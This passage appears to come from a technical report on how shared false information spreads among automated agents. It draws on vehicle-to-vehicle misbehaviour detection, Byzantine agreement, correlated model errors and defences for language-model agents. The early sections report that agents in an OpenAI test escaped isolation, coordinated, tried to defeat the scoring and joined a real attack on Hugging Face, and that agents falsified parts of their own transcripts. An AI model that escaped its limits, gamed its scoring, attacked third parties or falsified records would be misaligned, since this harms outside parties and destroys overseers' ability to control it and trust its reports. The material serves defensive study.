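Models from three companies joined the search, but they all read the same chat, and their different training gave them no independent information about whether the list existed. Asking o3 where the 93 addresses came from would have been the most useful check. Searching for the file was a much weaker test, because an agent that finds nothing can't tell whether the file is missing or never existed, just as a pilot who sees no other aircraft can't be sure that none are nearby.

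The agents also had some reason to doubt the human corrections. Visitors could post in the chat, and some used it to distract the agents, for example by encouraging them to look at pictures of cats. However, the agents had no better reason to believe o3 than to believe a stranger.

The agents did not adopt everything they received. Gemini emailed an image for the story to all the others, and they ignored it. AI Digest does not know why some information entered the group's memory and some did not. One possible reason is that the agents needed 100 guests for the event and the list seemed to provide them, while the story already had pictures. The agents eventually accepted that the list had never existed, and 23 people attended the event on 18 June.

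### A false belief shared by hundreds of agents

A much larger incident occurred in July 2026, during an internal OpenAI test of how well agents could exploit software flaws. The agents were not serving customers, and OpenAI had intended to keep them isolated, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. About 700 then took part in a real attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) studied more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' main message board and about 1,300 transcripts of their work.

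Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete in the intended way. They soon worked out answers that would have passed, but believed the automated scoring would also check how they had obtained them. Hundreds of agents spent days trying to defeat this check, which, as Wijk and colleagues understand it, OpenAI had never implemented. This effort led to the attack on Hugging Face, mainly because the agents hoped to find clues about how the scoring worked.

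The belief was reasonable. According to their instructions, the agents would fail if they used any other approach, and a published paper about the test seemed to confirm that the scoring would check this. Many agents could have reached the same conclusion independently by reading these texts. Repetition also contributed, since the agent that started the message board told a newcomer that the scoring was strict. The investigation did not measure how many agents acquired the belief each way.

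Correcting the belief might have prevented the attack but would not have made the agents honest. If they had known nobody was checking their methods, they could have submitted the answers they already had. They also recognised that the attack was outside their task, but joined partly because they were inclined to help the other agents.

### How often do agents catch a shared error?

Investigators used detailed records to establish how an error spread in one incident, but even these records have weaknesses. Wijk and colleagues had too much text to read themselves, so they relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and they often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. The agents under investigation had also falsified small parts of the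 record in about 7% of the transcripts.

It is harder to estimate how common such incidents are, because that requires counting the cases in which nothing went wrong. Aviation has part of this count. Aircraft broadcast every resolution advisory automatically, so Hoag and Sirigu could report more than 5,000 worldwide in February 2025 and show that the cluster on 1 March was unusual. But aircraft do not broadcast traffic advisories, and pilots do not have to report them. This is one reason CBS News counted at least 12 affected crews, while Longo and colleagues identified only ten aircraft.

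Deployed AI agents have no comparable system. Reid and colleagues point out that researchers often cannot agree on how to measure how often even single agents fail. Most incidents that become public either did serious damage or happened where outsiders could watch, as in the AI Village. When agents reject a false claim, there is usually nothing to report, just as when trading programs ignore a false headline.

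Ten public failures could therefore remain after agents caught 10 of 20 shared errors, a poor record, or 9,990 of 10,000, a very good one. To find out which is closer to the truth, operators would have to record the false claims their agents rejected as well as the ones they acted on.

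## How well do checks on message content work?

An agent can reject a false message only by comparing it with something else. A vehicle can check messages against the laws of motion, which limit where a car can be and how quickly it can get there. Language-model agents need some other reference, because no such law limits a claim that a data source has moved or that a mailing list exists.

### Four checks on a vehicle's report

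V2X researchers use *plausibility checks* to test whether a message is possible or likely. The main ones work as follows:

- *Possible range.* Radio messages travel a limited distance. If a car normally hears others up to 500 metres away and a sender claims to be 2 kilometres away, the claim is probably false.
- *Possible speed.* The receiver divides the distance between two reported positions by the time between them. It rejects the report if the result is faster than a car can go.
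- *Consistency with earlier messages.* The receiver compares that implied speed with the speed the sender reports. A related check flags a sender whose reported position barely changes.
- *Signal strength.* Radio signals weaken with distance. If a sender claims to be 20 metres away but its signal is as faint as one from 400 metres, the claimed position is suspect.

Suppose a sender reports a position 100 metres along a road and, one second later, a position 220 metres along it. Both reports give its speed as 30 metres per second. Both positions are within radio range, so the range check accepts them. But a car would have to travel at 120 metres per second (432 km/h) to cover that distance, so the second report fails the speed check. It also fails the consistency check, because the implied and reported speeds differ by 90 metres per second. If the second position had been 145 metres, the implied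 speed would be 45 metres per second (162 km/h), which many cars can reach. Only the consistency check could then flag the message, and only if it allowed a difference of less than 15 metres per second.

In the simulation by Gaber and colleagues, a stationary vehicle reported a speed of 46.19 metres per second. A consistency check would probably have caught this. If the vehicle reported its position accurately, that position never changed, and even a very lenient check would have flagged the mismatch.

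The false acceleration that set two other vehicles moving is harder for content checks to catch. A car that really accelerated from rest at 1.9 metres per second squared would cover only 0.95 metres in the first second, which is within the error of many satellite positions. By then the second vehicle had already reacted. More generally, Gambigliani Zoccoli, Trabucco and colleagues (2026) explain in *Cooperative misbehavior detection algorithm* that false messages can pass both plausibility and consistency checks if they stay within physical limits.

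### The cost of false alarms

Three measures describe how well a check works. The *detection rate* is the share of false messages it flags. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of honest messages it flags. *Precision* is the share of flagged messages that are false.

Even a low false-alarm rate can produce many false alarms in dense traffic, because each car receives so many messages. In the busiest simulations by van der Heijden and colleagues, one car received up to 5,468 messages in 100 seconds, with each sender transmitting once a second. Real vehicles can transmit up to ten times a second. At that rate, the car would receive about 550 messages a second if none were lost.

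If a car receives 500 honest messages a second and its check has a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the check raises a false alarm every two seconds, or 1,800 an hour. Suppose an attacker is within range for one hour in every 1,000 hours of driving and sends ten false messages a second, of which the check detects 90%. Over those 1,000 hours, the car gets 32,400 correct alarms and 1.8 million false ones, so precision is only 1.8%.

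A designer can reduce false alarms by waiting until several messages from the same sender look wrong. This suits a system that decides over time whom to trust. It is less useful against a false report of an accident just ahead, because a car may have to brake before a second message arrives.

### Which checks catch which false positions

In 2018, researchers had no public dataset for comparing these checks. Van der Heijden and colleagues created one, VeReMi, by running 225 simulations of traffic in Luxembourg. They combined five kinds of false position with three proportions of attackers and three traffic densities, and repeated each combination five times. The table summarises how three checks performed.

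| Position the attacker reported | Range check | Speed-consistency check | Minimum-movement check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same fixed point each time | Good | Poor | Good |
| The true position plus a fixed shift | Weak | Very poor | No use |
| A random point anywhere in the area | Good | Good | No use |
| A random point near the true position | Weak | Good | No use |
| The true position, then a false stop | Weak | Good | Good in dense traffic |

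The range and speed checks catch different attacks. The range check often catches random false positions across town, because they are out of radio range, but it usually misses those near the true position. The speed check detects random positions nearby because the sender appears to jump about. It misses a fixed shift, which moves every position by the same amount and leaves the distances between them correct.

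Another check flagged unknown senders that first appeared close by, since a real vehicle usually approaches from a distance. It did not outperform the other checks in any test.

When attackers falsely claimed a fixed position, the range check failed in the vehicles near that position, because the claim was within their range. Those vehicles are also the most likely to brake or swerve for a car that is not there.

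Braking by honest cars caused many of the speed check's false alarms. Suppose a car travelling at 14 metres per second brakes at 6 metres per second squared. One second later it has moved 11 metres, which implies a speed of 11 metres per second, but it reports its current speed of 8. The difference of 3 metres per second exceeds 2.5, the strictest limit van der Heijden and colleagues tested. Reporting ten times a second would cut the difference to 0.3, but it would also magnify errors in position, since half a metre of error over a tenth of a second looks like 5 metres per second.

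### Checking against the radio signal

Signal strength can reveal a fixed shift because it does not depend on the message's content. So, Petit and Starobinski (2019), in *Physical Layer Plausibility Checks for Misbehavior Detection in V2X Networks*, used honest messages to work out the normal range of signal strengths at each distance, metre by metre. A receiver then calculates how far away the sender claims to be and checks whether the signal falls in the normal range for that distance. Their best method keeps a running score for each sender:

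new score = (1 − α) × old score + α × m

Here m is 1 if the latest signal is normal for the claimed distance and 0 otherwise, and α sets how much weight the latest message gets. The receiver classifies a sender as an attacker when the sender's score falls below a level that 99.7% of honest vehicles stay above.

On the VeReMi attacks, this method had a detection rate of 83.73% and a precision of 95.91%. Classifying a sender as an attacker after a single abnormal signal detected slightly more attackers but reduced precision to 92.94%. Waiting until most of the sender's signals were abnormal raised precision to 99.96% but lowered the detection rate to 62.80%.

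The signal-strength method's main advantage was against fixed shifts, where it detected 72%. *Self-reliant misbehavior detection in V2X networks* (So's 2019 thesis) had earlier fed the results of location and movement checks into two machine-learning classifiers. The classifiers detected only 18% to 19% of the fixed shifts, but did slightly better than signal strength against random points near the true position.

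The high precision depends partly on how common attackers were in the test. The figures and the method's overall accuracy of 93.76% imply that about 31% of the senders were attackers and that the method wrongly accused about 1.6% of honest ones. If only one sender in 1,000 were an attacker and the method's error rates stayed the same, precision would fall to about 5%. Performance on real roads could also be lower because So and colleagues chose the value of α that gave the highest accuracy on the simulated data.

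### Newer data and current scores

*VeReMi Extension* (2020) added realistic sensor errors and more kinds of attack. *VeReMi NextGen* (Hermann, Remmers and colleagues, 2026) has 15 attacks, city and motorway traffic, and cautious, normal and aggressive drivers. Its attacks, which include false braking, reversed headings and delayed messages, are harder to detect than those in the 2020 version. Its vehicles also change pseudonyms, which makes consistency checks harder because the receiver may not know which earlier messages came from the same vehicle. It has no signal-strength data, so researchers can't use it to test So and colleagues' method.

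Current detectors learn from examples instead of applying a few fixed rules. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Misbehavior Detection Under Partially Observable V2X Data*, Sedar and Kalalas (2026) trained a neural network to read a sequence of messages and classify the sender's behaviour as honest or false. Training rewards correct answers and penalises a missed falsehood more than a false alarm. They compared the network with XGBoost, a widely used method based on decision trees, on data from the extended VeReMi family. The scores below are F1 scores, which combine precision P and detection rate R as 2PR/(P + R) and equal 1 for a perfect detector.

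| What the attacker falsified | XGBoost, complete data | Neural network, complete data | Neural network, 20% of values missing at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed position | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.58 |
| Position with a fixed shift | 0.72 | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| Random position | 0.78 | 0.97 | 0.86 |
| Random speed | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| Delayed messages | 0.55 | 0.82 | 0.78 |

The network detected most of these attacks very well when the data was complete. Real data has gaps caused by lost radio messages and sensor faults, and the network's scores fell when values were missing at random. When the gaps followed a pattern related to the data, the network still scored between 0.80 and 0.93 with 20% of values missing.

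The score of 0.98 for fixed shifts is surprising, because a fixed shift leaves a vehicle's movements consistent. The network may have learned where vehicles normally drive in the simulated town and flagged positions off the road. That knowledge might not carry over to another town. *VeReMi NextGen* uses separate areas for training and testing, so high scores on it would be better evidence that a detector works on unfamiliar roads.

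### Tracking claims between language-model agents

When agents exchange text, software can check a claim against what the group has already established. Xie and colleagues built a layer of software that intercepts each message before another agent reads it. The layer handles a message in four steps:

1. A language model splits the message into separate claims.
2. A smaller model compares each claim with a record of confirmed claims. It labels the claim *green* if it follows from the record, *red* if it contradicts the record, and *yellow* if neither is true.
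3. The layer treats yellow claims according to its setting. *Speed* marks them as uncertain and passes them on. *Balanced* verifies those that come from influential agents, such as a hub. *Strict* verifies them all, using outside evidence and a language model as judge.
4. If any claim is red, the layer returns the message to its sender with the conflicting evidence and asks for a rewrite. Otherwise it releases the message.

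In the web-shop example, suppose the record shows which payment service the customer chose. The planner writes that the shop will use a different service and will deliver to Norway. The first claim is red, so the planner must correct it before the designer sees the message. The second is yellow if the record does not mention delivery. If the layer passes on a yellow claim without verifying it, the claim does not enter the record as confirmed, however often agents repeat it.

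Xie and colleagues tested the layer on MetaGPT, AutoGen and LangGraph, using false claims in data analysis, mathematics and general-knowledge tasks. They compared it with three alternatives. In *self-reflection*, each agent reviews its own message before sending it. If AGrail classifies a message as unsafe, it replaces the whole message with a placeholder. A control-flow guard checks whether one agent may hand work to another, without examining individual claims. The table gives averages over all the tests, with text measured in tokens, the short pieces of words that a model processes.

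| Defence | Final result free of the falsehood | Free of it and usable | Tokens per safe result | Seconds per safe result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reflection | 32% | 32% | 12,749 | 92 |
| AGrail | 79% | 11% | 19,902 | 99 |
| Control-flow guard | 76% | 16% | 13,323 | 65 |
| Claim tracking, Speed | 89% | 88% | 21,227 | 150 |
| Claim tracking, Balanced | 93% | 91% | 30,844 | 180 |
| Claim tracking, Strict | 94% | 93% | 57,610 | 218 |

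AGrail and the control-flow guard stopped many falsehoods, but they usually stopped the work as well. Claim tracking did better because it can reject one claim and let the sender keep the rest of the message. Speed, the setting that used the least text, provided most of the benefit. Strict used almost three times as much text as Speed and protected another 5% of runs.

The 89% figure is an average, and some results were much weaker. In LangGraph, the Speed setting kept the falsehood out of the final result in only 58% of runs for one kind of false message. For another kind, all three settings did so in 76.7% of runs, so verifying more claims made no difference. The averages also include plain false claims, which rarely affected the final work even without a defence. Leaving those out lowers the averages to about 86%, 90% and 93%.

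Xie and colleagues also removed parts of the layer one at a time. Without the step that splits messages into claims, 40% of final results were free of the falsehood, though this varied greatly between runs. Without screening and verification the figure was 14%, and without blocking it was 3%, almost the same as the 2% with no defence. Detecting a false claim therefore did little good unless the layer also kept it from the next agent.

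### Errors in the claim checker

The small model that labels claims was right 71.2% of the time on a set of statements that people had labelled. Its most dangerous mistake is to label an unsupported claim green, because the layer then releases the claim and adds it to the record. It made this mistake on 2.3% of the statements that did not follow from the evidence.

The 2.3% error rate is very uncertain. The published percentages fit a test of 52 statements, 44 of which did not follow from the evidence, so 2.3% would be one mistake in 44. With so few statements, the true rate could be above 10%. Even at 2.3%, if the layer checks ten unsupported claims and its mistakes are independent, there is about a 21% chance that at least one claim enters the record as confirmed.

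A larger version of the same model made no such mistake on these statements and was right 82.7% of the time overall. GPT-4o mini, a general-purpose language model, was right 78.8% of the time overall but wrongly gave a green label to 20.5% of the statements that did not follow. Overall accuracy therefore does not reliably show which model is safest for this job.

### Checking claims against a model's own knowledge

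*Goal-Aware Identification and Rectification of Misinformation in Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Mi and colleagues, 2025) presents ARGUS, which places a corrective agent on some of the links between other agents. The corrective agent reads each message sentence by sentence, compares the claims with what its language model learned in training, and rewrites those that seem wrong. The warning that Becker and colleagues gave their debaters also relied partly on the models' own knowledge, but ARGUS uses a separate agent to check the claims.

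The corrective agent cannot watch every link, so ARGUS first assigns it to those that lie on the largest number of shortest paths between agents. After each round, the agent guesses what the false information is meant to make the group believe. ARGUS then reassigns the agent to links based on how closely their messages resemble that guess and how important and busy the links are.

To test ARGUS, Li and colleagues created MisinfoTask, a set of 108 realistic tasks, each with four to eight plausible but false arguments. They put these in one agent's instructions, in one agent's tool, or in a document store that all the agents shared. Without a defence, false information lowered the success rate from 87.47% to 67.70%. In the main comparison of four models, ARGUS raised the success rate under attack by about 7 percentage points on average, to about 78%. Asking agents to check themselves added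 only one or two points.

ARGUS helped least when the falsehood was in the shared document store. The average gain there was 5 points, compared with about 8 for false instructions and 9 for a false tool. One likely reason is that agents can read the store directly, while the corrective agent sees only messages on the links it watches.

With ARGUS, where the corrective agent looked mattered more than whether it already knew the correct answer. Li and colleagues scored how far the final output served the falsehood, on a scale from 0 to 10. For the document store, the score was 4.93 without a defence and 3.93 with ARGUS. Preventing the corrective agent from moving between links raised the score to 4.56. Giving the agent the correct answer lowered the score only to 3.77, so better knowledge would not have solved most of the problem.

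Li and colleagues define misinformation as falsehoods that contradict a model's existing knowledge, so these results apply only to falsehoods of that kind. They say that time-sensitive information from outside sources will probably need other defences. A model's training data cannot show whether a tariff changed this morning or a car has just stopped around the next bend, and agents rely on shared channels mostly for this kind of news.

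### Recording why an agent believes something

When neither a confirmed record nor a model's own knowledge settles a question, an agent can at least limit how much one weak source changes its beliefs, meaning the claims it stores and uses to guide its actions. *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes storing each belief outside the model, along with its strength, its uncertainty, the evidence for it, the reliability of its source, and its vulnerability to manipulation. If new information would change a belief a great deal on little evidence, the software limits or rejects the change.

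The proposal also gives less weight to agreement that may not be independent. Software multiplies the weight of other agents' agreement by a number between 0 and 1. The number is lower if the sources depend on one another, the evidence is weak, the agents seem to be coordinating, or all the agreement comes from one cluster.

In the AI Village, such a record could have traced every mention of the 93-person mailing list back to o3. The empty file and the agents' saved notes would have counted as the same source. The agents would still have needed to record these links correctly, which is difficult when one agent rephrases another's claim without naming the source.

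Tests of a prototype give some support for checking message content. In 1,013 cases of deception involving images and text, a model gave an unsafe response 67.92% of the time, and the checks reduced this to 8.19%. They wrongly blocked 1.00% of harmless cases. In 400 other cases, they reduced the use of malicious tools from 6.50% to zero without blocking any safe ones. Neither test involved a group of agents that had all read one false source, so the rule for discounting agreement still needs a direct test. False blocks would also add up at scale, since an agent that makes 1,000 honest updates a day would lose about ten of them.

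Li and colleagues note that the extra layer can accumulate errors of its own, especially in simple tasks that agents already do well. It may also threaten privacy if it records which of a person's beliefs are easiest to change. They therefore recommend the layer mainly where evidence is uncertain and someone may later need to account for a decision.

### When the reference is wrong

Each check can catch only falsehoods that conflict with its reference. If the reference is wrong, the check can accept falsehoods that match it and reject true messages.

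| Check | Reference | What it can catch | Possible result of a wrong reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | The receiver's position and normal radio range | Positions too far away | A car with a false position of its own rejects honest neighbours |
| Speed and consistency | The sender's earlier messages | Jumps, and speeds that do not match movement | A true position looks like a jump after a false one |
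| Signal strength | Normal signal strength at each distance | Positions at the wrong distance | Honest vehicles look suspicious |
| Claim tracking | Confirmed claims and outside evidence | Contradictions | The layer blocks corrections |
| ARGUS | What a model learned in training | Errors about established facts | The corrective agent replaces news with outdated information |
| Belief records | Stored evidence and ratings of sources | Large changes based on weak evidence | A source with too high a rating gets through |

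In the Aave price error, a cap meant to block implausibly high prices relied on a stored rate that was too low, so it replaced the correct price with a false one. Without that check, Aave would have used the correct price.

A shared reference can also create the correlated failure that checks are meant to prevent. So and colleagues suggest that roadside units could send passing cars the normal signal strengths for the area. If one unit sent false values, every car that relied on them could make the same mistakes about which senders were honest. As a fallback, the researchers suggest that a car could measure the normal values itself or with its neighbours. But it would have to match each signal to a distance, and if it took that distance from the positions other vehicles report, false positions could distort the new reference too.

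## Do independent sources help?

An agent can guard against errors in one source by consulting several. How much this helps depends less on the number of sources than on whether a single fault could make them all wrong. If ten news outlets copy one agency report, a trading program that reads all ten is still relying on one source, and a mistake in the report appears ten times. Two reporters who each saw the event are a better check, because they are less likely to both make the same mistake. *Source diversity* means relying on sources whose errors have different causes.

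A formula from survey statistics gives a rough measure of the difference. If k sources have an average correlation of ρ between their errors, they are worth about as much as

effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent sources. Ten perfect copies (ρ = 1) count as one source, and ten unrelated sources (ρ = 0) count as ten. At a correlation of 0.3, ten sources count as 2.7, and even an unlimited number would count as only 3.3.

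### Medians and trimmed averages

Suppose five sensors measure the distance to a stationary lorry 40 metres ahead. Three read 39, 40 and 41 metres, and two faulty ones read 90 and 95. The average is 61 metres, but the median, the middle value, is 41. If at most two of the five readings are false, the median lies within the range of the correct ones, however extreme the false readings are.

Now suppose three of the sensors share a timing circuit that adds 50 metres, so the readings are 40, 41, 89, 90 and 91. The median is 89, and the two correct readings look like the faulty ones.

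Taking the median price across several markets is suitable when the error affects only one of them. In the October 2025 cryptocurrency crash, the median price of the token USDe across Binance and two other exchanges would have been about $0.99, compared with $0.65 on Binance.

A group of agents can use a similar method to settle on a common number, such as a speed. LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues designed one for networks in which each agent hears only its neighbours (*Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks*, 2013). The designer chooses F, the number of faulty agents to tolerate. In each round, an agent discards up to F of the highest values above its own and up to F of the lowest values below it, then averages the rest with its own value. If F is 1 and an agent at 50 hears 48, 52, 53 and 95, it discards 48 and 95 and moves to about 51.7.

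This works only if the network has enough links between its parts. For example, two groups of five agents might start at 10 and 20 respectively, with each agent hearing everyone in its own group and one member of the other. With F set to 1, every agent discards the only outside value it hears, so the groups never agree, even though no agent is faulty. *Toward Resilient Monitoring and Control of Distributed Cyber Physical Systems*, a set of slides on the method, defines the property the network needs, called *robustness*. Roughly, to tolerate F faulty agents, enough members of any two separate groups must each hear from at least F + 1 agents outside their own group.

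Trimming removes unusual values whether they are false or true. If nine agents repeat a false reading and a tenth has measured the true value, the nine discard the tenth's value.

### How many faulty members a group can tolerate

Agents that must agree on a single action face a further difficulty, because a faulty agent can send different messages to different members. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) describes this as a group of generals who must agree on a plan although some are traitors. If messages are unsigned, the loyal generals can be sure of agreeing only if they make up more than two-thirds of the group, or n > 3m, where n is the number of participants and m the number of faulty ones (Dr. Dobb's, *The Lamport, Pease, and Shostak Algorithm*).

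Three participants cannot reliably agree if one of them is a traitor. Suppose a commander gives orders to two lieutenants, B and C. B receives the order "attack", but C says the commander told him to retreat. Either the commander gave two different orders or C is lying, and B cannot tell which.

With a third lieutenant, D, the group can tolerate one traitor. Each lieutenant passes on the order it received, then follows the majority of the three versions it has. If C lies, B still has "attack" from both the commander and D. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are honest and end up with the same three versions, so they make the same choice. Unforgeable signatures would remove the two-thirds condition in this model, because C could no longer misreport the commander's order.

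The guarantee holds only if the number of faulty participants stays within a limit, and a common source can make enough of them wrong at once to exceed it. For example, a group of ten agents can tolerate three faulty members. If each agent is wrong 5% of the time and their errors are independent, four or more are wrong at the same time about 0.1% of the time. If four of them instead read one feed, which is false 1% of the time and misleads all four whenever it is false, the group exceeds its limit at least 1% of the time, or about ten times as often, even though each agent is still wrong 5% of the time overall.

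Agreeing on a claim also does not make it true. If an honest commander relays a false report, the procedure ensures that every honest lieutenant acts on it. A common source therefore sets the same error floor here as it does for majority votes.

### Cross-checks on the road

Traffic is a good test of independent sources because a camera and a radio message can describe the same car and fail for different reasons. Shen, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Data Spoofing in Connected Vehicle based Intelligent Traffic Signal Control*, used simulated roadside cameras to protect I-SIG, the signal-control system that a single false vehicle could disrupt.

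The main obstacle was range. Their cameras covered 91 metres, while vehicle radios typically reach more than 300 metres, and the false vehicles in the known attacks were usually about 300 metres from the junction. The detector therefore works outwards from what the cameras can see:

1. Within camera range, it compares each vehicle's report with the camera's measurement.
2. Beyond that range, it estimates where each vehicle should be from the one ahead. A car following another at 15 metres per second, with a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and a stopping distance of 8 metres, should be about 30 metres behind it. A car with nothing close ahead should be travelling at the speed limit.
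3. It takes the five vehicles whose reports differ most from these estimates and recalculates the signal plan without each one. If removing a vehicle cuts the predicted delay by more than a set percentage, the detector flags it.

The table shows the share of attacks detected at three false-alarm rates.

| Vehicles with radios | 7% false alarms | 3% false alarms | 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
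| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 75% | 100% | 96.0% | 70.1% |
| 50% | 99.5% | 98.1% | 78.5% |
| 25% | 95.4% | 82.0% | 69.6% |

The first row involves a different attack from the others, so not all of its advantage comes from having more radios. These rates apply to each set of reports that the controller uses for one plan. A 67-minute simulated run contained 70 to 140 such sets, so a 7% false-alarm rate would produce roughly five to ten false alarms in a run without an attack. That may be acceptable if the controller only leaves a vehicle out of one plan, but not if a driver loses their credentials after each alarm.

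Vehicles can also check one another. In *collaborative perception*, they share sensor data to see past obstructions. In *On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception* (2023), Zhang, Jin and colleagues had each vehicle share a map that marked the space around it as free, occupied or unknown. Software merged the maps and compared them with the list of detected objects. It raised an alarm if a car was reported in a space that another vehicle had marked as free, or if an occupied space on the road had no reported car. The method detected 91.5% of attacks with a false-alarm rate below 3%.

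The method requires at least one honest vehicle with a view of the disputed spot. In the simulated traffic, honest vehicles' maps covered 99.9% of the area within 10 metres of the target vehicle and 95.6% within 30 metres. The maps must also describe the same moment. When Zhang and colleagues added timing errors and did not correct for them, the method detected only 35% of invented objects at a low false-alarm rate.

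An attacker can also hide one lie among many true reports. A vehicle that reports on 20 objects and lies about the same one in every sensor frame still sends 95% true reports. *Don't Let One Lie Survive A Hundred Truths* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a method called SABER, which compares each vehicle's reports with those of other vehicles. When a vehicle's reports on an object look persistently wrong, SABER keeps a separate record for that vehicle and object. The lowest score among a vehicle's records limits how far the system trusts it. The table compares SABER with three earlier methods against an attacker that hides or invents one car by altering the sensor data it shares. False alarms are honest vehicles that were flagged.

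| Method | Basis for trust | Hidden car: detected | Hidden car: false alarms | Invented car: detected | Invented car: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROBOSAC | Overall match with the receiver's own detections | 3.9% | 3.5% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| LUCIA | Overall match of sensor features | 30.0% | 27.7% | 27.1% | 27.4% |
| MATE | One score per vehicle | 94.7% | 26.0% | 34.3% | 20.7% |
| SABER | Separate scores for suspicious objects | 85.9% | 1.3% | 87.6% | 1.4% |

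ROBOSAC and LUCIA flagged the attacker about as often as they flagged an honest vehicle, so they were almost no use here. LUCIA did much better against an attack that altered the whole shared map, detecting 90.9% of attackers with 3.3% false alarms.

Liu and colleagues also tested letting a sender's own reports count towards the reference used to judge it. In a version where vehicles shared lists of objects, this cut detection of hidden cars from 90.3% to 5.5% and of invented cars from 100% to zero. A different alarm threshold could recover some of the loss, but only with more false alarms than the full method produced.

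### Different models, similar mistakes

Separately written programs can still fail on the same cases, partly because some cases are hard for everyone. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, tested engineers' long-held hope that separate teams would make different mistakes. They used 27 programs that students at two universities wrote independently from one specification. Across a million test cases, the programs failed together far more often than they would have if their errors were independent.

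Language models have much more in common than those students did, including large amounts of training text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

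Question writers try to make some wrong answers tempting, so models should share more errors than random choice would predict. But the questions don't fully explain the shared errors, because some pairs of models had more in common than others. Models from the same company, or with the same basic design, shared more errors. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

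In measurements from 2026, adding models consistently brought much less independence than their number suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, so by the formula above the nine votes were worth about 2.2 independent ones. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, compared with 71.8% for the best single model and about 94% expected from independent judges of the same quality. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong about one time in eleven. The reference answer was the majority view of 100 people, so some of these "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences.

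Groups with the same average correlation can also differ in how often the worst case happens, when all the agents fail together. Suppose a group has three agents, A, B and C, and each is wrong half the time. In one such group, four outcomes are equally likely: all three are wrong, only A is wrong, only B is wrong, or only C is wrong. In another, the four equally likely outcomes are that none are wrong, only A and B are wrong, only A and C are wrong, or only B and C are wrong. In both groups, any two agents are wrong together a quarter of the time, just as if they were independent. But all three are wrong together a quarter of the time in the first group and never in the second.

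Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 competition mathematics problems. All the models were wrong on the same 17 problems, or 5.2%, so a vote among their answers could be right on at most 94.8% of the problems. A statistical model based on the correlations between pairs of models predicted that all of them would fail on only 2.3%. The 5.2% estimate rests on only 17 problems, and a mistake in the answer key would count as a failure by every model.

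Choosing models from different families helps less than one might expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two checkers both accept a false claim. If they wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, then

both accept = p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

If two checkers each accept 20% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both accept 9.8% of false claims. Reducing the correlation to 0.26 lowers this to 8.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but lowering each checker's error rate to 15% brings it down to 6.8%. Using slightly more accurate checkers can therefore help more than using checkers from different families.

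Mixing model families had an even smaller measured effect. Gorbett and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of 15 models to detect whether each model treated a claim as true. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families reduced the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate at which both models accepted a false claim fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that rate rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

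Choosing models by their measured behaviour gave somewhat better results. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) collected 38 models' responses to open-ended prompts and used file compression to estimate how much structure each pair of models shared. They then picked panels of five whose responses had the least in common. On unrelated test questions, these panels gave 11.4 wrong majority answers per 100 questions, about a tenth fewer than the 12.7 given by equally capable panels chosen at random.

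Independence on one task may not carry over to another. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), Claude's and Gemini's results on 62 tasks correlated at only 0.12, while a group of other models averaged 0.90. But in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), Claude's and Gemini's errors on 568 forecasting questions correlated at 0.74. That correlation is partly due to forecasting itself, because a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction. Still, human forecasters' errors typically correlate at only 0.1 to 0.3.

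Nobody gave the models a false document in these tests. A false document adds another shared cause of error, and using different models does not remove it, as the AI Village's mixed group showed. Mixing models may still help if some reject a falsehood that others accept, but only a source outside the shared channel can supply the missing evidence.

### Delay and disagreement

Checking a second source takes time. Zhang and colleagues' cross-check took 92 milliseconds, fast enough to finish before the next laser scan. SABER needs a pattern of errors, so an attack that lasts only one or two frames may end before it reacts. The roadside detector takes up to about 15 seconds to run on a small computer, plus 6 seconds to watch approaching vehicles. This is fast enough for traffic lights, since the attacks on I-SIG took around 18 minutes to build up congestion, but far too slow for a car that may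 need to brake.

More sources also produce more disagreements. With five sources that are each independently wrong 5% of the time, at least one is wrong roughly 23% of the time, so the agent needs a rule for deciding what to do when they disagree.

Suppose two independent sensors each detect 90% of real hazards and report a false one in 1% of safe situations. A car that brakes only when both report a hazard brakes falsely in 0.01% of safe situations but misses 19% of real hazards. A car that brakes when either reports one misses only 1% but brakes falsely in about 2% of safe situations. Aviation regulators accept more false alarms in order to miss fewer hazards, so pilots must normally obey a collision warning that nothing else confirms. There is more reason to require confirmation before a program makes a large, irreversible trade.

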